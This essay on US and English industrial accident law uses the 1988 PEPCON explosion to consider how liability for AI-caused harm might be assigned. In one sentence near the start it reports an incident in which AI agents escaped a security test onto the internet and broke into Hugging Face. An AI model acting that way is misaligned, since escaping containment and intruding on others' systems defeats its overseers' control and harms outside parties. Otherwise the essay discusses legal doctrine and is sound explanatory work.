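# Industrial accident law as a model for AI liability: lessons from the PEPCON explosion and other cases

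## How the law assigns liability when no one intended harm

Industrial accident law determines who pays when a factory, mine, reservoir or chemical store injures people or destroys property. In the United States it consists of tort law, which is the law of civil wrongs, and statutes on workers' compensation and workplace safety. Most of the accidents it covers are unintended, such as the 1988 explosion at the PEPCON chemical plant in Nevada. Scholars and legislators now look to the same rules for artificial intelligence because AI systems can also cause harm that no person intended. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which agents built by OpenAI got onto the internet during a security test and broke into the platform Hugging Face.

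### What an injured person must prove

A tort is an act or omission that causes harm of a kind the courts will remedy. The injured person (the plaintiff) sues the party they blame (the defendant), usually for money. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists three purposes of tort law, which are to compensate people for wrongful injuries, deter conduct that may injure, and punish those who wrongfully injure others. Most US tort law is state law, which judges developed case by case, so the rules vary somewhat by state.

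Accident victims most often sue in negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff has to prove four elements:

- Duty: the defendant owed the plaintiff some level of care, as a motorist does to pedestrians.
- Breach: the defendant fell short of that care.
- Causation: the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and the link between the two is direct enough to justify liability. Defendants typically answer only for injuries they could reasonably have anticipated.
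- Damage: the plaintiff suffered a loss that courts recognize. Personal injury and property damage qualify, but courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses such as lost revenue.

None of these elements requires the defendant to have intended harm. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is liable even without meaning to hit anyone. If the cyclist had to prove intent, hardly any road accident would lead to compensation, and drivers would have less reason to watch the road. Some torts do require intent, such as battery, which is a deliberate harmful or offensive contact. A defendant who commits one of these is more likely to owe punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation for the plaintiff's actual loss.

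In tort law, a defendant can intend harm without wanting it. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) points out that a plaintiff can establish intent by showing that the defendant knew with substantial certainty that harm would result. A plant operator that opens a valve knowing the water will flood a neighbor's field has legally intended the flood, even if it regrets the damage. An industrial accident ordinarily falls short of this standard, because the operator knew, or should have known, only that there was a risk of harm.

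### Negligence, strict liability and the Hand formula

Suppose a heated solvent tank at a paint factory explodes and wrecks a house across the road. In a negligence suit, the homeowner must show what the factory did wrong, such as skipping an inspection or running the heater with a broken thermostat. If the factory inspected the tank on schedule, and a weld failed from a flaw that no reasonable inspection would have found, the factory has not breached its duty of care and the homeowner bears the loss.

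Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. The factory's good inspection record therefore makes no difference. The homeowner still has to prove that the factory's tank did the damage, and how much, but the factory pays whether the cause was a hidden flaw or a missed inspection. Courts apply strict liability only to certain kinds of activity and harm, and much of the argument about AI is over whether AI belongs among them.

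"Reasonable care" is a vague phrase. The best-known attempt to make it precise comes from Judge Learned Hand, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a federal appeals case about a barge. The *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944 after a deckhand and a harbormaster had readjusted her lines. She ran against a tanker, whose propeller holed her, and sank. Her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. Had he been aboard, he could have called on two nearby tugs with pumps to keep her afloat. Hand wrote that an owner's duty to guard against such accidents depends on three quantities: the probability of the accident (P), the size of the loss if it happens (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent when

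B < P × L.

Suppose the paint factory's tank has a 1 in 500 chance of exploding in any year, and an explosion would do $30 million of damage. The expected loss is 1/500 × $30 million, or $60,000 a year. A cooling system that removes the danger costs $40,000 a year, which is less than the expected loss, so the factory is negligent if it goes without one. (If the system only made an explosion less likely, P would be the reduction in the chance.) If the system cost $90,000 a year, the factory could reasonably do without it, and under negligence the neighbors would bear the $30 million loss from an explosion themselves.

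Strict liability would shift that loss to the factory, but in this simple case it would not change whether the factory buys the cooling system. A factory that must pay for every explosion would still spend $40,000 to avoid an average loss of $60,000, and would still not spend $90,000. The example assumes, however, that a court can determine P, L and B and that the factory could pay $30 million, and either assumption could be wrong for a new technology.

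Hand put no figures into his formula. He reasoned from the crowding of a wartime harbor, the short January days and the modest burden of keeping a man aboard during working hours. He applied the formula to the party that had suffered the loss, the barge's owner, whose attendant was missing. The owner therefore recovered only two thirds of the damage from the sinking.

### Insurance and settlement

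The homeowner probably has property insurance, which covers damage to the house, and the factory probably has liability insurance, which covers what it owes to other people. If the homeowner's insurer pays $400,000 to rebuild, it acquires the right to recover that money from whoever caused the loss, a right called subrogation. The lawsuit may then be in the homeowner's name, though one insurer is in effect suing another. The homeowner gets a house without waiting for a court to decide about the weld, while the insurers dispute fault to settle which of them bears the loss.

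Insurance can also affect how much care a firm takes. In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) expects insurers to use the terms and prices of their policies to push firms that use AI toward caution while courts and regulators are still working out their approach. But she acknowledges the well-known problem of moral hazard, in which a firm that will not bear a loss itself has less reason to prevent it.

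Many claims end in a settlement, often without anyone admitting fault. Liability rules still matter, because each side bargains from its estimate of what a trial would bring. A plaintiff with an even chance of winning $1 million has a claim worth about $500,000 before legal costs, and a rule that makes fault harder to prove lowers that figure. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), makes this point about people injured by AI models, who may have to hire experts to show what a developer did wrong. He also notes that the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an early wrongful-death suit over a chatbot, along with four related cases. A federal trial judge had refused to dismiss *Garcia*, but the settlement means no jury will decide it and no appeals court will review it.

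### Precedent and analogy

A precedent is a court's decision on a disputed question of law that later courts have to respect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a court facing a binding precedent must either follow it or distinguish it by identifying a difference in the facts that justifies a narrower ruling. Most cases create no precedent because the parties agree about the law and dispute only what happened.

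An analogy binds a judge less than a precedent does. When no precedent covers a new case, a lawyer may argue that it resembles an old one closely enough to deserve the same result, but the judge may weigh the resemblance and reject it. The analogy's strength depends on why the earlier court decided as it did. In the encyclopedia's example, a person fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and the court held the manufacturer liable even though it had no contract with the drinker. A lawyer could read the decision as a rule about drinks, about anything people consume, or about any article that can injure someone if it is made carelessly. The broadest reading covers the most new cases but also leaves the most room to argue that a given case is different.

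The general duty of reasonable care already covers AI developers, as it covers everyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk of injury. But no decision about an exploding factory obliges a court to extend the special rules for hazardous industry to a language model. A judge may extend them by analogy if the reasons behind them also apply to AI, and a legislature may adopt them, change them or leave them alone. Farrar describes another analogy, proposed by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, three researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. They would sort AI systems as medieval English law sorted dogs, foxes and wolves, by how dangerous they are and whether an owner can answer for them.

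### Two meanings of "non-intentional"

An AI accident can be non-intentional because the firm meant no harm or because the technology has no intentions that the law recognizes. In an accident involving a solvent tank, only the firm's state of mind could matter. But an AI system can do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them.

When no one intended harm, a victim can be left with no claim. Ramakrishnan imagines that a developer's carelessness causes an AI sales agent to malfunction and defraud a customer. The developer did not intend the fraud, and the customer cannot sue the agent because it is not a legal person. The natural fallback is a negligence claim, but the customer has lost only money, and negligence law protects against purely economic loss only in narrow circumstances that do not include this one.

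In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) compare AI programs to legal agents, who act on behalf of someone else (the principal), except that the programs lack intentions. They argue that courts should therefore use objective standards, which measure conduct against what the law requires regardless of what anyone was thinking. Because a program cannot pay damages or obey an injunction, the standards must apply to the people and firms that design, train, host and use it. Ayres and Balkin add that nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a human agent with an AI one. For example, a firm that uses AI for work that demands a trustee's loyalty owes the same high standard of care as a human trustee.

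Ayres and Balkin base their main argument on why the law sometimes considers a defendant's state of mind. In US law, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The rule lets some harmful falsehoods go unpunished so that people will not be afraid to speak. Today's AI programs have no freedom of speech to protect, and the threat of a lawsuit does not frighten them into silence, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to extend the protection to them. If a language model invents a criminal record for a real person, they would ask whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing training data, testing the model and filtering its output.

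Negligence and strict liability are both objective standards, and Ayres and Balkin allow for either, although they favor negligence when discussing defamation. People who accept everything they say about intention can therefore still disagree about whether a careful developer should pay damages.

Gervais and Nay reject the premise that AI conduct cannot count as intentional. They argue that legal intent has always been a tool for assigning responsibility, and that courts already attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. They also ran an experiment in which an AI agent had to build a small web server while they introduced faults such as missing files and corrupted settings. In fifty trials, the agent never switched to a different goal and almost never just repeated a failed command. Courts infer purpose from this kind of persistence in people, but an agent that sticks to an assigned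 programming job has shown purpose toward the job, which is different from intending to injure anyone. The two positions also differ less in practice than they seem to. Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume, where necessary, that AI programs intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions, and Gervais and Nay would still hold human principals responsible for what the programs do.

Some defendants have instead blamed the machine. After Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger in 2022 that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill to forbid this defense, found no case in which it had succeeded.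 California enacted the ban anyway. Since January 1, 2026, Civil Code section 1714.46 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still present evidence on causation and foreseeability, and the plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim.

### The parties and the five positions

An AI accident usually involves more firms than the paint factory does. The developer trains the model, and the deployer, a firm or person, puts the system to use. There may be others between them. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes a market in which one company supplies a model, another builds an agent on it, and a customer gives the agent its tasks. Each might be careless in a different way. For example, the supplier might design the model carelessly,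 and the customer might choose or supervise the agent carelessly. Lior would look for whoever has the most control over the system, and expects that to be the developer at first and more often the operator as use spreads.

A third party is an injured person who is neither an employee nor a customer of the firm that caused the harm, such as a homeowner across the road from a factory. Third parties matter a great deal here because they never agreed to the risk and had no chance to bargain over it.

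Under existing US law, Ramakrishnan concludes, ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. The American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project to guide courts and regulators that began in October 2024, was still at the draft stage in June 2026. Five positions compete to shape what comes next:

- Advocates of strict liability, among them the legal scholars Gabriel Weil and Renee Henson, would make AI developers pay for some harms however careful they had been, as firms already do when they carry on an abnormally dangerous activity (an uncommon one that stays highly risky even when done carefully).
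- Ramakrishnan would build on negligence, and let a jury infer carelessness from the way a model malfunctioned.
- Tsalidis (2026), in *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, would treat the most advanced AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers, who answer for defects.
- Supporters of no-fault compensation, such as the legal scholar Jin Yoshikawa, would pay victims through social insurance and do away with most of the lawsuits.
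- Supporters of safety regulation would set rules that firms must follow before anyone is hurt, with penalties for breaking them.

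## The PEPCON explosion and who paid for it

On May 4, 1988, a fire and a series of explosions destroyed the PEPCON chemical plant near Henderson, Nevada, killing two people and injuring hundreds. Investigators never agreed on the cause. The lawsuits that followed involved the plant operator, its customers, a gas company, the makers of the plant's storage drums and the county government. In 1992 the parties settled before a jury could decide who was responsible.

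### The plant and its stockpile

The Pacific Engineering and Production Company of Nevada, or PEPCON, opened the plant in 1958. The plant made ammonium perchlorate, a chemical that supplies oxygen in solid rocket fuel. According to *Solid Rocket Motors* (1988), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, PEPCON and its neighbor Kerr-McGee made about 90 percent of the free world's supply. The largest user was the space shuttle, whose boosters needed about 1.7 million pounds for each launch.

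The shuttle stopped flying after the *Challenger* disaster of January 1986, but PEPCON kept producing. Damn Interesting's *The PEPCON Disaster* (2007), a popular history, attributes the surplus to government contracts that continued at the old volume. Rankin (2023), in *History of Nevada's Supreme Court Buildings*, writes that PEPCON was storing significant amounts for the federal government while the shuttles were grounded. Most estimates of the stock on the day of the fire fall between 8 and 9 million pounds, enough for about five launches.

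A 16-inch high-pressure natural gas main owned by Southwest Gas ran under the plant, within 12 feet of the batch house, where workers mixed and dried the chemical. The main was nearly a decade older than the plant. PEPCON had built in isolated desert, but by 1988 a marshmallow factory stood within 500 feet and the nearest homes were less than two miles away. Residents asked how such a plant could operate in an urban area, and the Las Vegas Sun's *In 1988, disaster struck as explosions rocked PEPCON* answers that the plant was there first.

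Ammonium perchlorate hardly burns by itself, but it makes almost anything else burn fast. Fewer people understood that a large stock of it could also detonate. The United States did not classify it as an explosive, and PEPCON maintained that it could not detonate. This would have mattered in a negligence suit, since a fast-spreading fire was much easier to foresee than an explosion that broke windows miles away.

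### The fire and the explosions

The fire began in the batch house at about 11:30 a.m. Workers turned hoses on it, but a strong wind drove it through the building's fiberglass panels and into drums of the chemical stacked outside. The first large explosion came at about 11:53 and the largest about four minutes later.

Reed (1988), in *Analysis of the Accidental Explosion at Pepcon, Henderson, Nevada, May 4, 1988*, estimated the size of the largest blast for Sandia National Laboratories. He surveyed broken windows and doors around the valley, worked out what air pressure would have caused the damage at each place, and calculated that an explosion equivalent to 250 tons of TNT on the ground would have produced those pressures. Other investigators, who used damage closer to the plant, told him that 500 tons was more likely, and he thought the evidence was too scattered to show which figure was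 right.

About 75 people escaped. Leroy Westerfield, the company's comptroller, died after staying to call the fire department, and Bruce Halker, the vice president of operations, died after staying to get employees out. By one count, 372 people were injured. GAO reported that three employees had lung damage and broken eardrums and about 70 had minor injuries, so most of the injured must have been third parties. Many of them had cuts from flying glass.

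The blasts damaged more than 3,000 buildings, according to The Daily Spectrum, a Utah newspaper. Clark County Fire Department's *The PEPCON Explosion* estimates damage to buildings other than the plant at $74 million. Other estimates of total damage reach about $100 million.

### Competing accounts of the cause

The county fire department blamed welding. Workers were repairing a building that wind had damaged, and Fire Chief Roy Parrish cited "spewing molten iron from an acetylene torch" in the Los Angeles Times article *Hazards at Nevada Plant Blamed for Explosion*. The department also found that poor housekeeping had contributed to the fire and the explosions.

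In the week after the disaster, PEPCON's chairman, Fred Gibson, blamed the gas main. He said it had leaked for at least 30 minutes before the fire, filling the ground under the pavement with gas that then caught fire for reasons unrelated to the plant's operations. Southwest Gas denied this and said its line had ruptured only after the first explosions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada Plant Operators Blame Blasts on Leaking Gas Main*.

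Steven Luzik, who investigated for the US Labor Department, thought the welding theory very unlikely, based on witness accounts and burn tests. The welders had finished 30 to 90 minutes before anyone noticed the fire, and the area where they worked had been thoroughly wet. To start the fire where witnesses first saw it, hot metal would have had to travel more than 70 feet, through and around a group of tanks.

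Luzik also found considerable evidence of gas leaks, including signs of burning under the plant's gas and telephone vaults. This gave PEPCON's theory some support, but he did not adopt it. He did not determine the source of ignition, but listed smoking, sparks from electrical equipment and gas ignited by friction among the probable sources.

The United Steelworkers, the union that represented the plant's workers, put most of the blame on the company. Its investigators interviewed employees for more than 40 hours and concluded that a small fire had started in a dryer. They focused on why it spread, pointing to combustible walls, poor storage, inadequate training and a lack of fire-suppression systems, and said that PEPCON had ignored warnings from workers. A company spokesman replied that the union knew nothing about making ammonium perchlorate.

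The union had an interest in defending its members, but others supported parts of its case. Luzik attributed the rapid spread of the fire mainly to the fiberglass panels and the closely spaced buildings. Nevada's workplace safety agency cited PEPCON for storing the chemical improperly, locking an exit gate and having employees fight fires without proper training, and proposed a fine of $36,455. Mike Wright, the union's safety director, later wrote that a colleague had visited the plant a year before the disaster and written a scathing report.

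Captain Robert James, the fire department's chief investigator, noted in Las Vegas Sun's *Full PEPCON explosion probe hampered* (1997) that Kerr-McGee, next door, had left space between its stocks of the chemical. A plaintiff could have used this to argue that PEPCON had neglected an affordable precaution. However, Kerr-McGee was not a model of care, since GAO reported that state inspectors had found similar violations there.

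The case against PEPCON was therefore stronger on the spread of the fire than on its start. If welding started the fire, someone at the plant had probably been careless, and if the gas main leaked, Southwest Gas might have been. But under either theory, PEPCON had chosen how much of the chemical to keep, how to store it and what to build around it. Union officials argued that even a leak would not excuse PEPCON's managers, because they had allowed a dangerous process so close to the main.

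Under strict liability, a homeowner suing PEPCON would have avoided much of this dispute, although PEPCON and Southwest Gas could still have disputed how to divide the damages.

### How the evidence deteriorated

Delays in reaching the site made the cause harder to establish, and the investigators blamed one another. Less than a week after the explosion, PEPCON obtained a restraining order from District Judge Donald Mosley that barred everyone, including the fire department, from removing or testing key evidence. "We were hog-tied in a lot of ways," James said nine years later. The order stayed in force for more than a week, until Mosley visited the site and let the department resume.

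Luzik described a different obstacle. The fire department's arson investigators controlled the site for several weeks, and the state's and PEPCON's own investigators could not enter until 13 days after the explosion. The state safety agency's first significant inspection came after 33 days. By then, people had disturbed the damaged areas and moved or removed key evidence. Both accounts could be true, since the company could have delayed the fire department's tests while the fire department kept other investigators out.

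In *PEPCON article from Chemical Safety headlines*, an email discussion among chemical safety specialists, Langerman (2018) recalled that the disaster never had a formal, unbiased investigation of the kind the US Chemical Safety Board now carries out. Teams working for the litigants did most of the investigating. They split the work into the fire's origin and its spread through piles, bins and drums, and Langerman led the work on drums. The most detailed research therefore came from people hired by one side or another, and no jury ever tested it.

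Missing evidence hurts the side with the burden of proof. In a negligence suit over how the fire started, that would have been the plaintiffs, even though they had neither controlled nor disturbed the site.

### The lawsuits

Property insurers paid for many of the repairs and then brought subrogation claims. In 1988, thirty of them sued together for more than $50 million. Deseret News' *Pepcon, Thiokol named in insurance suit* lists the defendants:

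- PEPCON's parent, American Pacific Corporation, along with PEPCON's president and other officers and directors. The insurers alleged negligence and recklessness in how the company made the chemical, controlled its hazards and stored it.
- Morton Thiokol, Aerojet General and United Technologies, which bought the chemical for rocket motors. The insurers alleged that these buyers had authorized its storage at Henderson and should have made sure that PEPCON stored it properly.
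- Hoover Universal and Russell-Stanley, which made and supplied the drums.
- Clark County, which the insurers accused of failing to inspect the plant and enforce safety rules.

The claim against the buyers depended on their alleged power over storage. If it had succeeded, companies with far more money than PEPCON would have been liable. The claim against the county, which had neither made nor bought the chemical, shows how widely the insurers looked for someone to share the loss.

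By 1992, one case before Judge Mosley covered nearly all the litigation. The parties included Southwest Gas, Westerfield's family, and the State Industrial Insurance System, Nevada's public workers' compensation insurer. They had spent four years gathering evidence from hundreds of witnesses and millions of pages of documents, and Mosley had set the trial for October 5.

### *Angell* and the cost of a courtroom

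The case was too big for Mosley's courtroom, so he ordered Clark County to arrange a larger one and the parties to reimburse the county for building, remodeling and leasing it. The district's chief judge ruled that they must also pay the salary of a retired judge, who would take over Mosley's other cases. PEPCON, Thiokol, Southwest Gas, several insurers and some of the individual plaintiffs asked the state's highest court to step in.

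They won on the main point in the Nevada Supreme Court's *Angell v. Eighth Judicial District Court of the State of Nevada* (1992). A Nevada court may charge costs to a party only where the legislature has specifically authorized it, and no statute or rule let a judge bill litigants for a courtroom or a judge's salary. Courts have some inherent power to demand what they need to function, but nobody had shown that the district court could not function without the parties' money. The justices added that access to the courts should not generally depend on whether litigants can afford the facilities.

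Some parties had earlier offered to pay so that the trial could start sooner. The Nevada Supreme Court had been willing to approve that arrangement, but it would not let a judge force parties to pay. It also declined to order the county to provide a new courtroom. The county was generally responsible for providing a suitable room, but the parties had not shown that its existing buildings were inadequate or too costly to adapt.

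In *Angell*, the court decided who pays for a courtroom in a mass disaster case. It did not consider whether PEPCON had been careless, whether the gas main had leaked, or whether storing millions of pounds of ammonium perchlorate should carry strict liability.

### The settlement

The parties settled in September 1992, weeks before the trial date. The payment from PEPCON's side is the best documented because its parent, American Pacific Corporation, had to report it to shareholders. The company's *Form 10-K* (1996), an annual report to the US securities regulator, records a contribution of about $15.6 million. American Pacific paid about $8.1 million of this in cash, and its liability insurer paid $7.5 million after a dispute over how much the policy covered.

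Damn Interesting and other accounts put PEPCON's liability insurance at only $1 million. If so, the insurer paid more than seven times the stated coverage, and it is unclear why. A policy's stated limit may therefore be a poor guide to what a firm can pay. Even $15.6 million was a small fraction of the damage.

The total is less certain. Rankin, a former Nevada insurance commissioner, and Damn Interesting both put it at $71 million. But in 1997 Neil Galatz, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, told Deseret News that the final amount was sealed and confidential. Neither later account explains how the figure became public, so $71 million is best treated as unconfirmed.

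If it is correct, PEPCON's parent and insurer paid about 22 percent, and other parties, including Southwest Gas, paid the remaining $55 million or so. These shares are poor evidence of who was at fault, and PEPCON's modest share may reflect its finances more than its responsibility. A defendant with little insurance can offer only a limited amount, while a richer one may pay to avoid the risk of a trial it might well win.

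The money went to injured people, the families of the dead, homeowners, businesses, local governments and insurers. According to Rankin, payments for damaged homes and vehicles covered the insurers' subrogation claims and the owners' deductibles. Langerman recalled that subrogation claims alone totaled $100 million. If that figure is right, the money could not have repaid the insurers in full, even if the injured had received nothing.

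The PEPCON case ended in a settlement, so it set no rule of liability. A settlement binds only those who join it, and a trial judge's rulings do not bind other courts. Lawyers therefore cannot cite PEPCON as authority for holding AI developers to either strict liability or negligence. The case is useful as an example of how firms and insurers divided the cost of an unintended disaster while its cause was still in dispute.

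### Who paid for the new plant

The federal government bore most of the cost of replacing PEPCON's plant, which the settlement did not cover. The explosion had destroyed about half the country's capacity to make ammonium perchlorate. NASA decided that space exploration and national security required two domestic manufacturers, and it wanted the lost capacity replaced as quickly as possible.

American Pacific built the new plant near Cedar City, Utah, through a subsidiary called Western Electrochemical. The subsidiary borrowed $92 million and added a surcharge to every pound it sold to repay the loan. Rocket contractors paid the surcharge and passed it on to NASA and the Defense Department. The government also guaranteed purchases of 20 million pounds a year for seven years. GAO reported that banks had wanted the government to guarantee the loan. The government refused, but under the plan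 it had to cover any construction cost that the surcharge had not recovered after seven years.

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Restoration of the Industrial Base for Ammonium Perchlorate Production* (1995) reports that the Defense Department agreed to cover 55 percent of the loan repayments, under an arrangement that also paid for improvements at Kerr-McGee. Demand for ammonium perchlorate then fell, and in March 1992 the department paid $54.9 million to end its obligations early. The auditors concluded that the spending was appropriate given what officials knew in 1989, but that it became unnecessary once the Soviet Union collapsed.

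American Pacific's cash contribution to the settlement was less than a tenth of what the new plant cost. The government was protecting its supply of rocket fuel, and there is no evidence that PEPCON had counted on a rescue. Still, a firm whose customers cannot do without it may lose less from a disaster than one would expect from the size of the damage, which weakens the incentive to prevent accidents that liability is supposed to create.

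The new site was about 15 miles from Cedar City, behind a line of mountains, and zoning kept other development away. In the Hand formula, the move reduced L, the size of the loss, whatever its effect on P, the probability of an accident. On July 30, 1997, an explosion at the Utah plant killed one person.

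## The case for strict liability

The people who lived near PEPCON earned nothing from ammonium perchlorate and had no say in how much of it the company kept. Supporters of strict liability argue that whoever profits from a hazard should pay for the harm it does, however careful they were. A business that leaves its neighbors to bear the cost of its accidents is cheaper to run than it should be. On this view, a business is worth running only if it can pay for its accidents and still make a profit.

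Supporters also argue that strict liability is practical because victims do not have to identify the operator's mistake. A plant operator knows far more about its process than the people it might injure, and an accident can destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

### The reservoir that flooded a mine

The modern doctrine comes from *Rylands v Fletcher*, decided in 1868 by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir for their mill. The builders found five old shafts filled with soil and rubbish, but did not know that these connected through disused mine workings under the site to Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. The weight of the water broke through the shafts and flooded the mine. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026), this happened twice, in 1860 and 1861,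 and Fletcher closed the mine after a warning from the inspector of mines.

Fletcher first sued in negligence, which was a poor fit. The engineer and contractor had not taken reasonable care over the shafts, but Rylands and Horrocks had left the work to them and knew of no weakness. The first court ruled against Fletcher by a majority, but an appeal court reversed that decision and the House of Lords upheld the reversal.

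Justice Blackburn, in the appeal court, wrote the rule that anyone who gathers on his land, for his own use, "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" is liable for the harm if it does escape. The owner could be excused if the escape was the victim's own fault, or perhaps if it was an act of God. Blackburn thought he was applying existing law, and compared the reservoir to straying cattle, a leaking privy and the fumes of an alkali works. In each case the neighbor had done nothing wrong, and there would have been no harm if the owner had not brought the thing there.

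In the House of Lords, Lord Cairns stated the rule in terms of a "non-natural use" of land. If water had collected naturally on the mill's land and drained into the mine, Fletcher would have had no claim, and it would have been up to him to leave a barrier. Rylands and Horrocks were liable because they had brought the water there. Lord Cranworth added that an owner whose dangerous thing escapes is responsible "however careful he may have been".

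The judges had recent disasters in mind. Dams had burst in 1852 and 1864. The second flood killed 238 people by the blog's count, and Cairns, then a barrister, had advised on compensation afterward.

Later judges narrowed the rule, as the House of Lords did in *Transco plc v. Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003). A pipe supplying water to 66 council flats leaked for a long time without anyone's negligence. The water washed away an embankment and left a high-pressure gas main unsupported. The gas company, Transco, sued the council for the cost of making the main safe and lost. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading opinion, considered piping water to flats entirely ordinary. He limited strict liability to extraordinary uses of land that involve something exceptionally dangerous if it escapes, however unlikely the escape. It must also escape from one occupier's land to another's, and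 the rule does not cover death or personal injury because it protects interests in land.

Bingham noted that few if any English claimants had won on the rule alone in the previous 60 years. Australia's highest court had made it part of negligence law in 1994. Bingham kept the rule because he thought liability without fault was just in some cases, however few. One of his examples was an explosion of chemicals stored for making munitions, similar to the one at PEPCON. Under his version of the rule, Henderson's homeowners could have recovered for damage to their houses, but the hundreds of injured people would have had to prove negligence.

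Bingham also agreed with an earlier judge that Parliament is generally better placed than the courts to impose strict liability on high-risk operations. A statute can name the activities it covers, so firms know in advance whether strict liability applies to them.

### Steam engines and dynamite

In *Powell v Fall* (1880), sparks from a steam traction engine on a public road set fire to a farmer's haystack. The English Court of Appeal held the owner liable even though the engine complied with the Locomotive Acts and its crew had not been negligent. The Acts allowed such engines on the roads but did not take away the right to sue for the damage they did.

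Lord Justice Bramwell, who had dissented in Fletcher's favor in the first *Rylands* court, put the economic argument for strict liability plainly in *Powell*. He said that a person who uses a dangerous machine should pay for the damage it causes. If the machine does not earn enough to cover that damage, it harms the public and its owner should stop using it. This argument does not depend on land or reservoirs, so it can apply to any technology that earns money for one party while endangering another.

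Several American courts rejected *Rylands* in the nineteenth century, partly because they thought everyone benefits from industry. Courts treated blasting differently. In *Hay v. Cohoes Company* (1849), a firm blasting a canal threw rock onto a neighbor's house, and New York's highest court held the firm liable without proof of negligence. The court treated the rock as a trespass, a physical invasion of the neighbor's property.

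This reasoning did not cover damage from vibration. In *Booth v. Rome, Watertown & Ogdensburg Terminal Railroad* (1893), blasting shook and damaged a house, and the same court required proof of negligence because nothing had landed on the property. Whether a homeowner had to prove negligence therefore depended on whether debris or a shock wave had caused the damage.

The court dropped the distinction in *Spano v. Perini Corporation* (1969). Contractors building a tunnel for New York City had set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from a garage in Brooklyn, wrecking the garage and damaging a car inside. Nobody proved that they had been careless. The court accepted that blasting was lawful and often necessary, but decided that the party blasting for its own profit should pay for the damage. Strict liability in this form does not condemn the activity, so the contractors could continue blasting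 as long as they paid for the damage they caused.

### The tests in the Restatements

American courts needed a way to tell activities like blasting from ordinary industry. Many turned to the Restatement of Torts, in which the American Law Institute summarizes the law that state courts have made. A Restatement does not bind a court unless the court adopts it. Most courts apply the second edition, according to Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*. Section 520 of that edition, published in 1977, lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous:

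- a high risk of some harm to people, land or personal property
- a likelihood that any harm will be serious
- a risk that reasonable care cannot remove
- an activity that is not in common usage
- a location unsuited to the activity
- dangers that outweigh the activity's value to the community.

A court does not have to find all six factors, but one alone is not enough. Most courts first consider whether reasonable care can remove the danger, because if it can, negligence law can deal with it. Under the Restatement's commentary, it is enough that a serious risk remains after all reasonable precautions, even if some conceivable precaution could remove it.

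An activity is in common usage if most people, or many people in the community, customarily carry it on. Driving is an example, and a driver who hits someone is normally liable only for negligence, even though cars kill many people. Courts and commentators have classified blasting, pile driving, releasing poisonous gas and producing nuclear energy as abnormally dangerous. In 1978 an Arkansas court added pumping propane from a truck into a storage tank.

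Under the fifth factor, an activity's status can change with its surroundings. A court could have found PEPCON's plant abnormally dangerous in 1988, after the city had grown toward it, even if a court in 1958 would not have.

Section 20 of the third Restatement, published in 2010, reduces the test to two parts. An activity is abnormally dangerous if:

1. it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and
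2. it is not one of common usage.

Plaintiffs have to satisfy both parts of the newer test, whereas under the older one they could make up for a weak factor with strong ones. But the newer test leaves out the activity's value to the community, so a firm cannot escape strict liability just by showing that its work is useful. The commentary defends the common-usage requirement by arguing that people tend to accept familiar risks and fear new ones, and that the law should respect this.

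### The limit set by *American Cyanamid*

The best-known limit on the doctrine comes from a lawsuit over a chemical leak near Chicago. In January 1979 a railroad tank car carrying 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid used to make plastics and fibers, began leaking in a yard run by the Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad. The authorities evacuated nearby homes. Illinois required the railroad to clean up the contamination, which cost it about $981,000. The railroad sued American Cyanamid, which had made and shipped the chemical.

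In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed a trial judge's decision to hold the manufacturer strictly liable for a leak of acrylonitrile from a railroad tank car. Judge Richard Posner first asked whether care could have prevented the accident. Acrylonitrile does not eat through a sound tank car, and the leak came from a faulty outlet, so he concluded that someone had probably failed to maintain or inspect the car properly. If so, ordinary care would have prevented the leak, and the threat of a negligence suit was enough to encourage that care. The court sent the railroad's negligence claim back to the trial judge.

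Posner also considered whether strict liability might lead the manufacturer to do something other than take more care, such as routing the chemical around Chicago. He doubted it because rail lines meet in big cities, so detours would be longer and might lead to more accidents.

When the railroad argued that acrylonitrile was extremely dangerous, Posner replied that abnormal dangerousness is "a property not of substances, but of activities". A deadly chemical can still be safe to ship if people do the job properly. PEPCON could have used this argument, since more space between its stocks of ammonium perchlorate would probably have slowed the fire.

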